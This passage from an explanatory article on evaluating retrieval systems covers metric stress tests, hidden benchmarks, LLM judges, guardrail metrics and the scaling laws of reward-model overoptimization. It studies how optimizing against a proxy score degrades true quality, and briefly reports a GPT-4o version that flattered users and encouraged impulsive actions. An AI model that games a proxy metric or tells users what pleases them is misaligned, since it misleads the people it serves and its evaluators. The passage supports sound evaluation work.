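| Move the relevant passage from first to fifth | 1 | 0.39 | Little change |

Both metrics fall when the relevant passage is missing, but neither is affected by the distractors, even though strong ones lower a generator's accuracy. nDCG also drops sharply when the relevant passage moves to fifth place, which seems to matter little to a generator that reads all five passages. So neither metric is a safe target for this chatbot on its own.

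The team can also add distractors one at a time and check that the metric falls a little with each. A metric that stays level until the fourth would miss smaller problems.

Bing has tested its relevance labels by switching off spelling correction, synonym handling and the use of click data. Thomas and colleagues have done the same kind of test for chatbots by altering the style of answers and removing sources. Google could have used this method to test the query count that its executives argued about in 2019. If a small trial had confirmed Ben Gomes's claim that turning off spelling correction would increase queries, the count would have failed the test, because it would have scored the worse search engine higher.

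Bing also keeps a record of past experiments whose effects on users it is reasonably sure of. Thomas and colleagues explain in *What Matters in a Measure* that a proposed metric has to separate the good changes in this record from the bad ones. These changes are more realistic than artificial faults, but a company needs years of experiments to collect them.

Controlled degradation has two weaknesses. First, the team must be right that the altered version is worse, which is easy to establish when it replaces today's news with last week's and harder when it replaces one relevant passage with another. Second, the method tests the metric on deliberately worsened outputs, but the outputs that reveal its flaws under over-optimisation are usually ones that score higher than anything seen before. Teams can partly address this by planting useless passages built to score well, such as passages stuffed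 with the question's own words. A metric that passes this test may still be vulnerable to tricks that nobody thought to include.

### Hidden test data

Once a team starts tuning, the most familiar precaution is to keep the test questions secret. The history of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public collection of tests for embedding models, illustrates why. Its leaderboard has become a standard way to choose a model. The current English version has 41 datasets covering seven kinds of task, including retrieval, according to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026).

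Developers can train on public benchmark datasets, or on similar questions from the same sources, without meaning to cheat. InfoQ (2025) reports that models may do well on public benchmarks but fall short in real use because they have been "indirectly trained" on the evaluation data. This explanation is plausible, but InfoQ does not measure the effect.

*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) compares models' scores on original datasets with their scores on harder versions. The table shows the results for four models on Banking77, where the task is to sort bank customers' questions by purpose, and on 20Newsgroups, where the task is to group posts by subject.

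| Model | Banking77, original | Banking77, harder | 20Newsgroups, original | 20Newsgroups, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92.4 | 83.9 | 59.3 | 44.9 |
| B | 92.0 | 79.6 | 54.2 | 50.7 |
| C | 92.3 | 87.6 | 59.7 | 52.7 |
| D | 90.9 | 84.6 | 46.3 | 33.9 |

On the original Banking77, the four models score within 1.5 points of one another. On the harder version, their scores spread over eight points, and the model that was last comes second. On 20Newsgroups, model A leads model B by five points on the original but trails it by nearly six on the harder version. Anyone choosing between them by the public score could easily have picked the less robust one.

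We would expect this result if developers had fitted their models to the public data, but harder text could also cause it by exposing an ordinary weakness in the models. Model B lost the most on Banking77 and the least on 20Newsgroups, so the table doesn't show that one model in particular is overfitted. Neither dataset tests retrieval.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, responded to the problem in October 2025 by announcing a retrieval benchmark that combines open and private datasets (*Introducing RTEB*, 2025). Developers can run the open tests themselves, but the maintainers run the private ones. The subjects include law, finance, code and healthcare, and the main score is nDCG@10.

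This check compares each model's average scores on the public and private data. A model may score lower on the private data simply because the questions are harder. But if most models score about five points lower and one scores fifteen points lower, the extra ten points suggest that this model was fitted to the public tests, or to something very like them.

Visitors to the leaderboard can't currently make that comparison. MTEB has temporarily removed the "Private" column from its *RTEB Multilingual* page, which lists 30 tasks in 22 languages, according to a note on the page. MTEB has also changed its code to base the ranking on the public tasks alone. For now, the published ranking is open to the same kind of fitting as the older benchmark.

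Even a working private benchmark is inconvenient. Developers have to ask the maintainers for a result, and they can't read the questions their model got wrong, which conflicts with the advice to examine individual cases. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* reported results only on RTEB's 16 open datasets. Outsiders must also trust that the hidden labels are sound.

A hidden test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a team submits 100 equally good versions of a retriever, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring version will appear about 2.5 points better than the rest. Netflix limited contestants to one submission a day partly for this reason.

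A newly written test doesn't have to be kept secret, because existing models can't have trained on it. *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (2026) used SkillRet, a public benchmark of 4,997 queries that appeared after the training data for all the models in the study had been collected. Later models can train on SkillRet, so someone has to keep writing new tests.

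Neither secrecy nor novelty helps if the metric counts the wrong thing, as when its labels reward topical match instead of answers.

### Keeping the judge out of development

If a language model grades the results, a team can keep that model out of the system it grades and out of everyday tuning. The main evidence for this comes from experiments with UMBRELA and Crucible, in which systems that used a judge, or something close to it, received inflated scores.

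It is harder to say how separate the judge has to be. Thomas and colleagues reject a general ban on language-model judges, partly because the same problem arises with people. They ask whether a doctor may grade documents that a similarly qualified doctor helped to sort. This is a fair objection to a ban, but a team can still reserve one particular judge for final tests.

A judge from another company may be less independent than it seems. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several language models whether 7,793 summaries were supported by the articles they summarised. The models agreed with human labels 70% to 74% of the time. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if their disagreements with the human labels had been unrelated.

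Some of that agreement probably comes from errors in the human labels, since people agreed with one another only 73% of the time on this task. When a label is wrong, two good judges will disagree with it in the same way. But the models may also have relied on the same misleading features, as Gehrmann suggests. A team that tunes with one model and tests with the other could then mistake a shared bias for confirmation.

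Developers can also train a system on a judge's scores without realising it. Gehrmann points out that developers often use evaluation metrics to produce training data for reward models (models trained to score outputs) and pay little attention to which metrics they use. A company that buys a reranker, for example, may not know whose grades the reranker was trained on.

The main drawback of a reserved judge is that developers can't use it for debugging. They need another judge for that, and they can use the reserved one only occasionally, because each decision based on its scores fits the system a little more closely to that judge.

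### Limits on several metrics

A guardrail metric is one that a change isn't meant to improve but must not worsen by more than a set amount. A team might tune its chatbot for correct answers while requiring that the rate of correct refusals fall by no more than one percentage point and response time rise by no more than a tenth of a second.

Combining metrics works best when they have different faults. Precision and nDCG computed from the same relevance labels will both be wrong wherever the labels are wrong. Thomas and colleagues recommend combining measures that are as different as possible, such as assessors' labels and users' clicks. If most of them improve, the improvement is more likely to be real.

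In *What Matters in a Measure*, Thomas and colleagues report that when Spotify recommended the most immediately relevant music, variety fell, although listeners who heard more varied music were more likely to keep their subscriptions. A measure of immediate relevance alone can miss this conflict. A limit on how far variety could fall would have revealed it before subscriptions suffered.

Using several metrics offers no protection if one dominates. OpenAI used expert feedback, safety evaluations and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to develop GPT-4o. According to Thomas and colleagues, OpenAI relied too heavily on these ratings, which produced a model that validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. A guardrail can also protect the wrong metric, as Facebook's limit on losses in "meaningful social interactions" did.

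Thomas and colleagues give no figures for how far a metric may fall, so a team has to choose its own limit. Suppose it allows correct refusals to fall by at most one point, and a test finds a loss of 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 1.0. The loss isn't statistically significant, but the true loss could still exceed the limit. A strict team would collect more data until the whole interval was above −1.

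More guardrails also mean more false alarms. If a harmless change has a 5% chance of setting off each of ten independent guardrails, it has a 40% chance of setting off at least one. Teams that see many false alarms may start to ignore real alarms.

Small permitted losses also add up. If ten releases each pass while lowering satisfaction by 0.5%, satisfaction falls by 4.9% in total. Adding up the gains from separate changes doesn't reliably give their combined effect. In an experiment with 26 combinations of supposed improvements to one search engine, the gain from most combinations differed from the sum of the individual gains, and some combinations made results worse overall. A long-term holdout can reveal the combined effect by keeping a group of users on the old system while everyone else gets the new features. Facebook has used holdouts of six months and Pinterest of a year. The drawback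 is that some users spend months without improvements that work.

### Fresh human checks

All these precautions are more reliable if people regularly examine new outputs. The most informative outputs to check are those that optimisation has just changed, because a judge or formula that worked on the old outputs may not work on the new ones.

Bing collects its gold labels from employees during their own searches, from contractors who go back through their search histories, and from a feedback button on the results page. The searchers give these labels at or near the time of the search, and other Bing employees review them.

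Fresh checks are noisy as well as expensive. Bing used to measure its performance on different queries every day, to keep up with news and sports events. The score varied so much from day to day that it was nearly useless for reporting progress, and the company later replaced fewer queries at a time. Thomas and colleagues also describe a metric that shifted because holidays affected the assessors' schedules and mood. A sensible compromise is to keep a stable core of queries for comparison and replace part of the set on a regular schedule.

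Sample size limits what a check can detect. If people compare old and new answers to 200 questions and have no real preference, the new answers will win between 43% and 57% of the comparisons by chance in 95% of such tests. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to between 47% and 53%. Most single changes to a retriever have effects too small to detect with 200 comparisons, so checking after a batch of changes makes more sense than checking after each one.

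Checking the metric against human judgements after each round of tuning can reveal over-optimisation as it develops. Suppose the metric rises by five points in each of three rounds, while the share of answers that people judge correct rises by four points, then two, then none. The team then has a good reason to stop tuning.

### How far to optimise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured that pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", quality of an answer. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences to serve as proxies.

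They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, using best-of-n selection (keeping the highest-scoring of n answers) and reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe the curves, they needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point. They used

d = √KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the answers that the optimised model gives. If nothing has changed, d is 0. For best-of-n, no measurement is needed, because

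KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. The gold score R, measured from a starting value of 0, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy. Roughly, a is how quickly optimisation raises the score at first, and b is how strongly over-optimisation lowers it again. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

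The best-of-n curve reaches its peak where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. That gives

d = a/(2b),

and a gold score of a²/(4b). At twice that distance, the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The two distances aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting point to achieve the same improvement.

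With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n selection would give these results:

| Answers generated (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at about 147 answers, but choosing from only six brings nearly three-quarters of the maximum. The numbers are invented, but the formula always gives 75% of the maximum gain at half the best distance. Stopping too early therefore loses fairly little of the gain, and it saves computation.

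To find the peak, a team would need to measure the true outcome at several distances, because the proxy score keeps rising past it. Dividing the best-of-n formula by d gives a straight line, R/d = a − bd, so two accurate measurements are enough in principle to recover a and b. In the example, the true scores at n = 10 and n = 100 give R/d values of 0.70 and 0.52.

The estimate is very sensitive to measurement error. If the team measured 0.78 and 1.05 instead of 0.83 and 1.00, it would put the peak at about 7,000 answers instead of 147. Following that estimate would lower the true score from 1.00 to 0.84. Measuring at more distances would help, and so would stopping at the last point where a fresh check showed a clear gain, instead of extrapolating.

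Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. In this study, the penalty worked like early stopping. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Fresh labels should do more. If a team divides the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new proxy on new labels before each one, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

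R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

The extra gain is bd log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen, which requires eight times as many new sets of labels. This prediction comes from the formula, not from an experiment. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail at some point as the rounds get shorter.

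These curves describe reward models, not retrieval metrics, and the gold standard was itself a model, so the experiments couldn't capture any difference between its scores and what people want. There are still reasons to expect a similar pattern elsewhere. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do essentially the same job, since both score the quality of a text. When researchers trained text generators to maximise the number of words shared with a reference answer, the generators produced relevant words in clumsy sentences. Training on metrics that compared meaning greatly reduced this problem. In the reward-model experiments, larger proxy models likewise had a smaller b, so a team could optimise further before the gold score fell.

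The exact formulas are unlikely to carry over to a reranker, because best-of-n draws every candidate at random from the same model, whereas a retriever puts its best candidates first. A retrieval team can instead record whatever it is increasing, such as the number of candidates, tuning rounds or training steps, and check how useful the answers are at several values. Liu and colleagues did this when they varied the number of candidates for RubricRanker. The team would have to repeat the check after a major change, such as a new generator or a different collection, because the change could move the point where the gains stop.
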